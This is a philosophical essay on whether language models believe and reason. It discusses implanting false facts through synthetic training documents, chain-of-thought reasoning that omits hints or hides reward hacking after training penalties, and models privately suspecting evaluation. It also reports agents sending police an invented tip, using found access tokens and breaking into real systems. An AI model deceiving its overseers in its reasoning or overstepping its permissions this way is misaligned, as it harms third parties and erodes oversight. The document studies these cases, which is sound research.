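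A model can also answer "no" both to a statement and to its negation, which is more worrying. If a person gave those answers one right after the other, we would doubt that she had understood the questions. But Li and colleagues asked Qwen the two questions separately, so when it answered one, it had no record of the other. A fairer comparison is with someone who answers the questions a year apart and has forgotten what she said. Cherniak's standard requires less consistency among beliefs that never come to mind together than among those that do, so the answers to the Fido questions, which were given in a single conversation, are stronger evidence of irrationality. Li and colleagues also sent Jev all the questions about a text together, and its probabilities were no more consistent with one another than before.

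So the inconsistency of current models doesn't seem worse in kind than ours. If belief required perfect rationality, neither the models in these tests nor any human would have beliefs. Cherniak's minimal standard requires only some of the useful inferences, and models that rarely fail at simple logic make many of them.

A model can fail to meet even that standard. With written reasoning turned off, Qwen3 0.6B, one of the smallest models that Hasan and colleagues tested, answered "yes" to 99.7% of the conclusions that followed from the premises and to about 97% of those that didn't. When asked whether the conclusions that followed were *false*, it also answered "yes" 84% of the time. Its answers hardly depended on the content of the questions. Nothing suggests that it has any view about Savir, so it would be a mistake to conclude that it believes both that Savir might be at the party and that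 this is false.

The better models clearly pass this part of Cherniak's test, but he also required a believer to take some of the actions that its beliefs and desires make appropriate. Yes-or-no questions can't show whether a model does that. Dennett thinks believers are the systems whose behaviour we can predict by attributing beliefs and desires to them, so someone who agrees with him would need to see what a model does when it has a goal to pursue.

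## A language model trained to accept a false fact

A fluent English speaker can tell at once that "the cat sat on the mat" is grammatical and that "cat the mat on sat" isn't. Her mind probably stores rules that let her do this, but she can't say what they are. Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, called such information *subdoxastic*, meaning below the level of belief. It helps produce beliefs, such as the belief that a sentence is grammatical, but Stich denied that it consists of beliefs.

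One reason is that people can usually report what they believe. Another is that beliefs are "inferentially promiscuous", meaning that almost any belief can lead to almost any conclusion when combined with suitable others. Suppose a speaker's mind stores a rule of grammar, and she comes to believe that if English has this rule, the linguist Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. She won't conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, because the stored rule only helps her understand and judge sentences. A linguist who *believed* that English had the rule would probably draw that conclusion.

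A language model's ability to report a claim is weak evidence that it believes the claim, since developers train models to produce sentences. A model might produce the sentence "Cakes bake at 450°F" and be unable to use the information in any other way. Testing whether the model can reason from the claim reveals more.

The argument that nothing can infer irrationally assumes that whatever infers has beliefs. Stich's distinction also threatens this premise. Gilbert Harman had argued that people use the stimulation of their retinas to infer how far away things are. Since he thought that only beliefs take part in inference, he saw some reason to say that people believe this retinal data. Stich agreed that such processes may well be inference, but concluded that inference doesn't require beliefs. If he is right, a system with only isolated states could make inferences, even bad ones, without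 believing anything. Boghossian would not call this inference, because it doesn't involve taking one thing to support another.

### Baking cakes at 450°F

Bakers usually bake cakes at about 350°F. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to make language models accept that the right temperature is 450°F, along with 23 other false facts. They mostly worked with Llama 3.3 70B, implanting one fact at a time, and compared three methods:

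- **Prompting.** They wrote 20 persuasive instructions for each fact and put the most effective one at the start of the conversation.
- **Editing.** They changed the numbers inside the model that link one thing to another, such as cakes to 350°F.
- **Training on documents.** Other models wrote 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and similar documents set in a world where the fact was true. The researchers then trained Llama to predict this text, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

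They tested whether the model could use the fact in tasks that didn't mention it. These included writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimating what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends partly on how hot the ovens run. Prompting and training led models to use most of the facts in such tasks, but editing mostly failed.

The false facts sometimes affected the model's answers to distantly related questions. In one case, the model was trained to accept that traders unconsciously prefer prices related to the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. When the researchers asked whether a finance degree should include more psychology and neuroscience, the model answered yes and cited the invented research on Fibonacci prices as a reason.

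A model can learn to repeat a fact without learning to use it. When all the documents paraphrased one description of the false world, the model answered direct questions about as well as it did after training on varied documents, but it applied the fact much less to distant questions.

Models trained on a false fact also mostly kept asserting it when challenged, unlike models that were only prompted with it. In August 2022, voters in Kansas rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion rights from the state constitution. The researchers implanted the false fact that it had passed by 52% to 48%. They then told the models that their training had included something false, and asked them to answer "according to what you actually believe, not what you were taught". The trained model still said that the amendment had passed, while the prompted model said that voters had defeated it. Trained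 models also held to most of the implanted facts through four rounds of argument with another model. Extra thinking made little difference, as Qwen3-32B changed sides partway through its reasoning at most 10% of the time.

To check whether the trained models were only playing along, Slocum and colleagues compared them with a model they had told to pretend a fact was true. They put both kinds of model in situations where a wrong answer would cause real harm. The pretending model often dropped the fact, but for moderately plausible facts the trained models kept it much more often. This is good evidence that the trained models weren't pretending, since someone who is only acting should stop when the stakes are high enough.

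In another experiment, every training document began with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. When asked, the model easily recognised such documents as untrustworthy, but training on them still implanted all but the most implausible false facts. A person who came to believe something by reading pages marked "false" would be reasoning very badly. It is less clear that the model reasoned at all, because training adjusts its internal numbers to make the text more probable. Like a Capgras patient's belief, the model's new belief may have a cause that is not a reason to hold it, even though the model can then draw sensible conclusions from it.

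To avoid training a new model for every fact, Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in the later paper *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a single model, based on Qwen3-8B, to accept any fact placed between special markers in its prompt. For example, they told it that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, then asked roughly how high above sea level Canada's capital is. They counted an answer as a success only if the model used the fact without mentioning that it came from the prompt. On simple questions about facts it had never trained on, the success rate rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 other facts and 86% after 10,000.

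These implanted facts held up less well when a user twice told the model it was wrong. Sutradhar and Roger also tried rewarding the model for not naming the prompt as its source. This raised the scores but, as they acknowledge, made them harder to trust, because a model could learn to stop mentioning the prompt without believing the fact any more strongly.

Training a separate model for each fact made the models worse at telling real things from invented ones, an ability that Sutradhar and Roger's single model mostly kept. So a model may accept a false fact partly because training has weakened this ability, and not only because it has learned something new about cakes. Researchers also cannot check independently whether an implanted belief is there. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that they have to use much the same tests as for any other belief.

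### Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?

An earlier experiment suggested that models can do very little with what they learn in training. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For some of the facts the name came first, and for others the description did. They then asked questions in both directions:

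| Order in training | Correct in the same order | Correct in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

When tested in reverse, GPT-3 gave the right name no higher a probability than a random one. The researchers found a similar gap with real people. For example, GPT-4 could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not say who her son is. Overall, it could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given one of those parents, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time.

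The models had no trouble reversing a fact that was in the prompt, so this doesn't seem to be a failure of simple logic. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared the two situations with Gemini 1.5 Flash. When the model had all the invented celebrity facts in its prompt, it reversed them almost perfectly. After training on the same facts, it got almost none right. Like Smith, who knew that flames ignite petrol but didn't think of it at the tank, the model could make the inference but couldn't recall the premise.

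The gap has since become much smaller. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of facts in the usual direction and 74% in reverse. Across 13 models, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones when the models could choose from a list of answers. Thinking before answering also narrowed the gap, perhaps because a model can run through likely names and check each one. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) likewise attributes the failures to the order of words in training rather than to a failure to understand that if someone is your mother, you are her child.

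Lampinen and colleagues found that trained models did better than chance at reversing facts that belonged to a larger body of knowledge. A model that has learned that birds include eagles may also have learned that eagles have wings, which gives it another way to infer that eagles are birds. Models also improved greatly when the researchers added the inferences themselves to the training data. Training a model to reason before it answers helps with isolated facts too, but such a model still does worse than one with the facts in its prompt, according to *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026).

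A model that can answer questions about a fact in both directions may not have connected the two. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained a small Gemma model to fill in hidden parts of sentences, which raised its score on reversed celebrity facts from almost zero to 45%. The score fell to zero if training never hid the name at the start of the sentence. The model's internal states for a fact and its reverse were far apart, and a simple classifier couldn't tell such a pair from a pair of unrelated facts. The model seems to have stored two separate entries instead of one fact, although these tests might have missed a more complicated link.

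### Four standards for a belief inside a model

If a model's answers can mislead us about what it has learned, we might look for its beliefs in its internal states. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, recommend this because researchers can inspect and alter every number in a model but can't pay it to bet honestly. They reject the argument that a system trained only to predict text can't have beliefs. Natural selection favoured people for leaving descendants rather than for believing truths, but people still track the truth because it is useful. A model might also track the truth because doing so helps it predict text. Hofweber and colleagues would reply that such states are beliefs only if being true is part of their function.

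Herrmann and Levinstein look for a way in which the model marks statements as true or false and uses the marks to decide what to write. They set four standards, each of which a model can meet to some degree:

- **Accuracy.** The marks are mostly right on subjects the model knows about.
- **Coherence.** The marks fit together, so that a statement and its negation don't both count as true.
- **Uniformity.** The model marks truth in the same way across different subjects.
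- **Use.** The marks affect what the model writes.

The false fact about cakes can still count as a belief, because the standard of accuracy applies to the model's marks in general. A false belief is just one that the model marks wrongly. Slocum and colleagues looked for such marks with a probe, a small program that takes a model's internal state as input but not the sentence that produced it. They trained the probe to separate true from false statements of general knowledge, and it also worked well on other collections of simple statements.

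A coherent model should mark 450°F as true and 350°F as false. Slocum and colleagues counted an implanted fact as successful only if the probe classified the implanted statement as true and the contradictory one as false. Most facts passed, except the most implausible ones. A belief about cakes should also fit with the model's other information about recipes. When Qwen3-32B reasoned about its implanted fact, it noted that 350°F is common advice but still chose 450°F, so it had at least detected the conflict.

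The evidence is mixed on whether the model represents implanted facts the same way it represents true ones. A probe trained on other subjects classified most implanted facts as true, which suggests that it does. But a stricter probe, trained specifically to distinguish implanted falsehoods from truths, identified most of the falsehoods. It missed the most plausible ones, including every false event dated after the model's original training data ended. This doesn't prove that the model disbelieves the facts the probe identified, because the synthetic documents used unusually many words that express surprise, and the probe may have detected that instead.

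Use is the hardest standard to check. The oven code can show that the model uses the information, but not that it uses whatever the probe detects. To test that, researchers would have to change what the probe detects inside the model and see whether the code went back to 350°F. Passing the ordinary probe isn't enough to show belief, because facts from the prompt also passed it, and the models often gave those up when challenged. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that such probes may detect how likely or coherent a statement is, not whether the model believes it.

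On balance, the cake fact meets these standards fairly well for something researchers deliberately implanted. How the model uses the fact is still the best evidence that the model believes it.

### Beliefs in fragments

Models accept other implanted facts in some situations but not in others. Slocum and colleagues trained a model to accept that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, when it actually weakens with the square. The model used the false law to solve physics problems, but it correctly identified the law as false when asked to find the error in a text that stated it.

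People can be like this too. David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These can't all be true. Lewis suggested that his beliefs had been divided into fragments, each consistent, and that different fragments guided him on different occasions. On this view, a person or a model can have information for one purpose and lack it for another. Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo give the example of someone who can't think of an English word ending in "mt" but agrees at once that "dreamt" is one. She had the information but couldn't use it to come up with the word. Similarly, models can fail to recall a reversed fact but still pick it out of a list.

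One might object that this explains nothing. When a model answers one question but not another, saying that the information is in a fragment available only for the first would just describe the failure again. It would be like explaining why a pill makes people sleepy by saying that it has a sleep-inducing power.

The objection is fair if the failure itself is our only evidence for the fragments. For the reversal curse, though, researchers can also predict which questions a model will fail from the order of words in its training text, and they can remove much of the failure by changing the training. In a model that answers in both directions, the internal states look like two separate entries. The case for fragments in the gravity model is weaker, because nobody has independently shown that it keeps one law for solving problems and another for checking texts.

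Fragments could also explain too much. If we posited a new fragment whenever a thinker contradicted herself, every fragment would be perfectly rational and nobody would ever reason badly. This would bring back Dennett's hard line, with many perfect believers instead of one. We should therefore posit a fragment only when it helps us predict what the thinker will do next, and treat her other contradictions as mistakes.

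### Does the model believe it?

When a model uses a piece of information in some relevant cases but not others, we might say that it has no belief, a weak belief, or a belief that it uses badly. Each description is right for some models.

A model that can complete one sentence about Daphne Barrington, but can't use the information in any other way, has no belief about her, only something closer to a stored rule of grammar. Cherniak's minimal inference condition supports this view, because it requires a believer to draw some useful conclusions. But a model's failure to reverse the sentence isn't enough to show that it lacks the belief, since it might still use the information whenever someone mentions her name.

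A weak belief is one held with little confidence. A model that was only 60% sure about cakes should hedge in both its recipes and its oven code. Weak belief therefore doesn't explain a model that confidently uses a fact in one task and confidently rejects it in another. Giving up a fact under pressure is better evidence of a weak belief, though not conclusive. Slocum and colleagues found that an invented web page could also persuade a model that hadn't been trained to accept false facts of falsehoods it had previously rejected.

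GPT-4 used its information about Tom Cruise's family badly. It gave his mother's name when asked, and could presumably have used it in other reasoning about him, but it didn't recall him when given the name "Mary Lee Pfeiffer". Since it never recalled the premise, GPT-4 failed to make an inference but didn't make a bad one. This is a much less serious fault in a reasoner than rejecting the conclusion while considering the premise.

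The gravity model is harder to classify. It could reject the implanted law only because it still had information about the real one, and it went wrong when it solved problems without using that information. On this reading, it resembles a student who uses the wrong formula in an exam and spots the mistake when told to check her work. But the researchers had told the model that the text contained an error, so it may just have picked out the least plausible claim. If it then used the correct law on the next problem without a reminder, that would be good evidence that it had changed its mind. If it went back to the cube law, it would be misleading to say simply that it believes either law, and we could predict its answers better by saying which law it uses for which task.

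## A language model whose written reasoning omits what moved it

Many language models now write out intermediate steps before they answer. This written reasoning, or chain of thought, looks like a full record of how the model got from the question to the answer, which Wason never had for his students.

But a model produces the steps the same way it produces the answer, one token at a time. Once it has written "lead melts easily", those words become part of the text it continues, so they can affect what comes next, though they may not. Developers usually train these models by rewarding correct final answers, and a model can earn that reward even if its steps don't describe how it found the answer.

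Suppose a multiple-choice question asks which metal melts at the lowest temperature: (A) lead, (B) tin, (C) zinc or (D) silver. A model correctly answers tin. Someone then adds a sentence saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. The model now writes that lead is soft, that plumbers can melt it with a torch, and that the answer is therefore A. It never mentions the professor, and its reasoning reads like a slightly careless argument. These steps can't fully explain the answer, because the model chose tin before the sentence was added.

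Better written steps wouldn't show how the model reached its answer either, because an argument can be valid even if nobody used it to reach its conclusion. A student who copies "x = 7" from her neighbour can still write a valid derivation above it.

### Adding a hint to the question

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, ran this kind of test on a large scale. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, and examined the cases where a model switched to the hinted answer. The hints included a professor's opinion, an answer placed in the question's hidden data, and an answer described as obtained through unauthorised access. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that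 mentioned it, so the models weren't leaving it out just to be brief.

In another experiment, the researchers rewarded a model for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The model learned to choose them more than 99% of the time. In five of the six versions, it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time.

The rates depend heavily on the test. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that R1 described the influence of such cues 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without the extra training in reasoning. The evaluation organisation METR (2025), in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, used hints so complicated that models had to work through them in writing to use them, and the models almost always showed what they were doing. So a model is most likely to leave out a hint it can use without writing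 anything down.

A hint may also only settle a close choice. If a model was already undecided between lead and tin, its reasoning about plumbers could have influenced the answer more than the professor's hint did. The written reasoning would then be incomplete rather than irrelevant.

### A penalty on the wrong text

Training can change what a model writes about its methods without improving the methods. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes Google's approach to this problem. In one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacks are shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the task properly, such as writing a program that passes its tests without solving the problem.

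*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's written reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

This was a small run that didn't contribute to any model Google released. But in a similar run where the written reasoning was no longer visible to the grading process, the amount of talk about hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty itself made the model stop mentioning its hacks. Anyone judging the model by its written reasoning would have thought it was becoming more honest.

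### People who give the wrong reasons

People also leave out what moved them. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked shoppers which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best. The pairs were identical, but 40% chose the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. The shoppers explained their choices by the knit or feel of the fabric. Nobody mentioned position, and when the experimenters asked whether it might have mattered, nearly everyone said no.

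In another experiment, people memorised pairs of words and then named a detergent. Those who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide. They said they chose it because it was the best-known brand, their mother used it or they liked the box. Psychologists call this *confabulation*, which means sincerely giving a false explanation.

Nisbett and Wilson suggested that people often explain their choices by working out what would plausibly have caused them. Outsiders who only hear about an experiment tend to suggest the same causes as the participants. On this account, a shopper's explanation is an inference, and it is sensible because fabric usually matters more than position, even though her conclusion about herself is false.

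None of this makes us doubt that she has beliefs. She believes the stockings on the right are the best, and would buy them if she wanted good stockings. So a model's false account of its own reasoning can't show that it has no beliefs, unless hers shows that she has none.

But the shopper explains her choice after making it, so her explanation can't have caused it, whereas the model writes its steps before its answer, so they might have caused the answer. We also have good reason to call the shopper sincere, because she has beliefs about why she chose as she did and is reporting them. A model that writes about plumbers may have no beliefs about its own reasons, and could instead be writing the kind of justification that usually comes before such an answer.

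### Looking inside the model

Researchers can sometimes check a model's account of its reasoning against its internal activity. In March 2025, Anthropic published a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Some of its internal pathways estimated the total, while others worked out the last digit, and together they produced 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model incorrectly said that it had added 6 and 9 and carried the 1, the method children learn at school.

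The same study found steps that the model used but didn't write. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude represented Texas internally before it answered "Austin". The researchers replaced this representation with the one for California, and the answer changed to "Sacramento". This is much better evidence than just finding a representation of Texas inside the model, because it shows that the answer depended on that representation.

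In another case, which resembles the professor's hint, Claude had to find the cosine of a large number and the question suggested an answer. Claude sometimes worked backwards from that answer, picking intermediate steps that would lead to it.

More recently, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found a small set of internal representations that a model can put into words, bring to mind on request and use for many kinds of reasoning. Much more processing happens outside this set. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) explains that each of these representations is linked to a word, which can be "on the model's mind" without appearing in what it writes. If the pathways that do the sum lie outside this set, that might be why Claude misdescribes how it adds.

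Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains another method, which turns internal activity directly into sentences. One copy of a model describes the numbers that make up an internal state, and a second copy tries to reconstruct those numbers from the description alone. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close to the original.

When Claude was tested on whether it would do something destructive while writing code, these descriptions of its activations indicated 16% of the time that it suspected a test, although it never wrote this down. The figure was 26% on a set of standard programming problems and below 1% in real conversations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) say in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that in such cases Claude "believed, but did not say" that it was being evaluated.

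The low figure for real conversations suggests that the method detects something about tests, but it's less clear that it detects a belief. Test problems often look artificial, and the descriptions may reflect that instead. Training also rewards the descriptions only for allowing a good reconstruction, not for being true, and Anthropic warns that they sometimes include details that aren't in the original text. To show that Claude believed it was in a test, researchers would also need evidence that this internal state affected what it did, like the evidence from replacing Texas.

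Other methods can mislead in a similar way. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out that several methods for explaining AI models produce plausible explanations even for networks with random, untrained connections. The title refers to a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis of the time found activity in the fish that predicted the emotions in the pictures.

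In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's team has moved from trying to fully understand models' mechanisms to research that could help with AI safety now or within about 18 months. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe a similar change at Google DeepMind in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Lindsey considers tools that turn internal activity into text promising, but not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard against bad behaviour. These tools are also becoming more necessary, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. That improvement also means METR's reassuring result may not last.

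### Did the model infer its answer from the hint?

If the model chose lead because a professor had recommended it, it may have reasoned rather well. A professor's opinion is evidence about melting points that many people would rely on. Even an answer obtained through unauthorised access is strong evidence of which answer will count as correct. So leaving out the hint may be a fault in what the model wrote, not in how it reached its answer.

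The model may not have inferred anything from the hint, though. According to Boghossian's taking condition, it did so only if it took the professor's opinion to support the answer and chose the answer for that reason. It could have done this without mentioning the professor, since people rarely mention everything they rely on, but its silence leaves us with little evidence that it did. The stocking shoppers are an easier case because they firmly denied that position mattered. Position probably influenced them without their taking it as a reason, as fun influences the gloomy man.

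On Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's architectural account, whether the model made an inference depends on the mechanism. The model may have a general way of getting from "an expert says that P" to "P" that depends on how these thoughts are structured and not on what P is. That would be inference, even if the model never endorsed it. Or the letter A may have become more probable only because it had just appeared, as "Curiosity killed the" makes "cat" more probable. A model that works this way would follow hints on any subject without inferring anything from them.

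We could tell these apart by changing the hint. If we add that the professor is always wrong about metals, a model reasoning from the professor's opinion should avoid A, while a model only repeating a letter should still choose it. METR's complicated hints also help, because a model can't follow them by repeating a letter. It has to work out which answer they point to, so it is much more plausible that it infers its answer from them.

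### Report or working?

Calling written reasoning "unfaithful" assumes it's meant to report how the model found its answer. Some of it reads that way, but much of it is more like the working in the margin of an exam paper. Writing "7 × 8 = 56, carry the 5" is part of doing the calculation rather than a description of an earlier one.

A model often needs this kind of working for long calculations. Millière and Buckner, in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, note that some problems have too many steps for a model to solve in a single pass through its layers. If the model writes down a result, it can start the next step from there, as people do on paper. This may be one reason DeepSeek V4 Flash did so much better on logic problems when it could reason before answering.

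But that improvement doesn't show that the model bases its answer on the content of the steps. Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which models did better after training on invalid or even nonsensical steps, and the validity of the steps had little to do with whether the answer was right. Extra text may help a model by allowing it to do more computation, whatever the words mean.

Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer by inserting a mistake into the reasoning and letting the model continue. This works because the model's next word depends on the text so far, regardless of who wrote it. Lanham and colleagues (2023) ran this test in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* and found that the model usually changed its answer to fit the altered steps on some tasks, but hardly ever did on others.

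If we change "lead is soft" to "lead is hard" in the model's written reasoning and it still answers A, it probably didn't infer A from the softness of lead. Even if writing "therefore" counts as taking one thing to support another, the model doesn't meet the taking condition, because it didn't draw the conclusion *for that reason*. Nor did it make an inference on the architectural account, because no rule led from the written premise to the answer. If the answer does change, the premise was at least a cause of it, but we would need to know more about the mechanism to call the process inference.

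*Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (Jeong, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence about that mechanism. It found that models are in recognisably different internal states when they set up a problem, break it into parts or make a deduction. The same word is represented differently depending on which kind of step it appears in. Hiding the earlier reasoning from the model changed its states at the start of a new step. So the word "therefore" in a deduction is tied to a distinct internal state, though these results don't show that the final answer depends on the deduction.

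A sentence can also both help the model work out its answer and report what moved it. If the model had written "the professor says A, so I'll go with A", it would have said what moved it and perhaps also made itself more likely to choose A. When the model omits the professor, the written steps may still be an honest part of working out the answer, but they mislead anyone who reads them as a report of what moved it.

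### The case that models do not reason

Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, argues that language models don't reason at all, which would mean that all these questions start from a false assumption. On the definitions he surveys, reasoning is thinking in a logical and systematic way. He describes a language model as a Markov kernel, a function that takes a limited stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token. He argues that nothing in this function guarantees logical consistency, and that training only makes it reproduce regularities in the text it learned from.

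Højer proposes two measures of how closely a model imitates logic:

- **Stability under rewording.** If two texts are logically equivalent, the model's probabilities for what comes next should differ by no more than a small amount, *ε*.
- **Following a rule.** If a conclusion follows from some premises by a rule such as modus ponens, the model should give the conclusion a probability of at least 1 − *δ*, where *δ* is small.

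Suppose a model reads the premises "If it rained, the streets are wet" and "It rained." It gives "wet" a probability of 0.95 and "dry" 0.05, so its *δ* is 0.05. When someone rewords the premises, it gives "wet" 0.70 and "dry" 0.30. A change of 0.25 is large when only the wording differs. According to Højer, such changes show that the apparent reasoning was only regularities in the data.

He is right that neither measure has to be close to zero. But people don't score close to zero either. Few people solved Wason's puzzle with letters and numbers, but nearly all solved a version with envelopes and stamps that had the same logic. If reasoning has to be stable under rewording, hardly anyone reasons. Højer's definition seems to rule out bad reasoning by the choice of words, in the same way as defining a belief as the kind of state that ideally rational systems have.

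Millière and Buckner say that arguments of this general kind commit a "redescription fallacy". Developers first train a model to predict tokens, but it doesn't follow that the model only predicts tokens. Later training gives it other aims, and we can't infer from the aim of training what the trained system does to achieve it. Similarly, calling a model a Markov kernel means that its output depends on its input, but leaves open whether it gets from one to the other by reasoning. A person's next word depends on the current state of her brain and what she hears, and this doesn't show that she isn't thinking.

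Højer could reply that good answers aren't enough and that we still need positive evidence of reasoning. This demand is fair, because models sometimes fail simple variations on trick questions like whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers, which suggests they have memorised the familiar version. Millière and Buckner therefore look for procedures inside models that work the same way whatever the content.

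The clearest example they give is a small model that learned to trace variables through computer programs. If a program sets *a* to 7, *b* to *a* and *c* to *b*, the model must work out that *c* is 7. Early in training it relied on shallow shortcuts, but later it developed a mechanism for following such chains with any variables and values. This is close to what Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum require, though it's not clear that the model's internal states have the sentence-like structure they have in mind. Models trained on ordinary text seem messier. Some have a general mechanism for syllogisms, but what they know about the world can override it. People likewise accept an invalid argument more readily if they find its conclusion believable.

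So whether models reason depends partly on what reasoning requires. Millière and Buckner think the case for model reasoning is weak if reasoning requires beliefs and a grasp of why the premises support the conclusion, and much stronger if it requires only the right kind of internal procedure. In the Dallas example, an internal step clearly helped produce the answer, but the model might have got from Texas to Austin by a learned association.

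Stoljar and Zhang make a sceptical argument, summarised by Millière and Buckner, that is much like the one Stich found in Dennett. They argue that a language model has only facts about words to go on, such as how often "bananas" appears near "yellow". These facts are poor evidence about fruit, so a model that drew conclusions about bananas from them would be inferring very badly. Since thinking requires some rationality, they conclude that the model doesn't think about bananas, though it might still think about words.

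Millière and Buckner answer that a model may have internal states that represent bananas and not just the word, in which case its premises needn't be about words. Text also seems to be better evidence about bananas than the argument allows. People who have seen bananas wrote much of it, and they wrote "yellow" largely because bananas are yellow. Someone who had never seen a banana could learn a good deal about them from such text. If a model did sometimes draw a conclusion about the world from a mere pattern in words, it would be making a bad inference, as people do when they believe a slogan because they have heard it so often. Such inferences would support the conclusion that the model doesn't think only if it made almost no good ones.

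## An AI agent that sent the police a false tip

An AI agent is a language model that can also take actions, such as clicking buttons and filling in forms on a website. These actions add to the little evidence we get from a model's answers about what it is trying to do. On 18 July 2026, an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 opened PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a Philadelphia police site, and submitted a tip it had invented about a real murder.

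Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* (2025) places Haiku 4.5 in the company's "small, fast" class of models. The model was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages" when it reached a page about an unsolved homicide. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes what it wrote in the form to the police: "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area". It also gave the name of a street that appeared on the page, but the page contained no description of a suspect. The agent asked the police to contact it if the information was relevant, but left the name and contact fields empty when it submitted the form.

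The agent's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they didn't prohibit submitting forms.

The tip was marked as spam and never reached a detective. Anthropic found it on 28 September and told the police on 7 or 8 October, depending on the account. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police hadn't known about the tip until then. The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable".

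Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the tip among several things its models did on real websites, and says that the cases so far "had minimal real-world impact". Anthropic attributed most of them to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop. For example, Claude Mythos 5 found access tokens in the settings file of a local government's property map and used them to query the server directly. But persistence doesn't explain the tip, because nothing was in the agent's way. Anthropic's tentative view was that Claude "appears to have only been producing example content for the task" and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. It added that further analysis might change this view.

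### Four explanations

When the boy at the lemonade stand gave the wrong change, he might have had a false belief, a dishonest motive, bad arithmetic or sticky pennies. Much the same choice of explanations is open here. Each leads us to expect something different from the agent, and each suggests a different remedy:

| Explanation | How to check it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The agent believed that the form was fake or that nobody would read it. | Make it obvious that the site is real. The agent should stop sending tips. | Tell agents which sites are real. |
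| It knew that the form was real, but acted without considering this. | Ask it, just before it submits, who will read the tip. It should answer correctly and stop. | Make agents pause before any action they can't undo. |
| It had an aim that Anthropic didn't share, such as misleading the police. | Block the form. It should look for another way to reach the police. | Change the training that produced the aim. |
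| No belief explains it. | Repeat the task with trivial changes. It should do different things for no apparent reason. | Limit what agents are able to do. |

The wording of the tip is evidence against the idea that the agent planned to mislead the police. The tip asked them to get in touch but gave them no way to do it. Someone trying to mislead them would be unlikely to write that. The empty fields make more sense if the agent was following the rule about personal data and filling in the rest of the form with the sort of thing people write there.

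That is close to Anthropic's explanation, and if it's right, the agent resembles Smith, who held a match to a petrol tank because what he knew about fire didn't come to mind. Haiku could presumably have said what a police tip line is for, but we can't tell from what it wrote whether it had any view about *this* form. There is no claim in the explanation quoted in Bot Mutiny that the agent took the site for a fake.

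A false belief seems the obvious explanation for another set of cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. If they attacked real companies only because they believed the instructions, correcting that belief should have stopped them.

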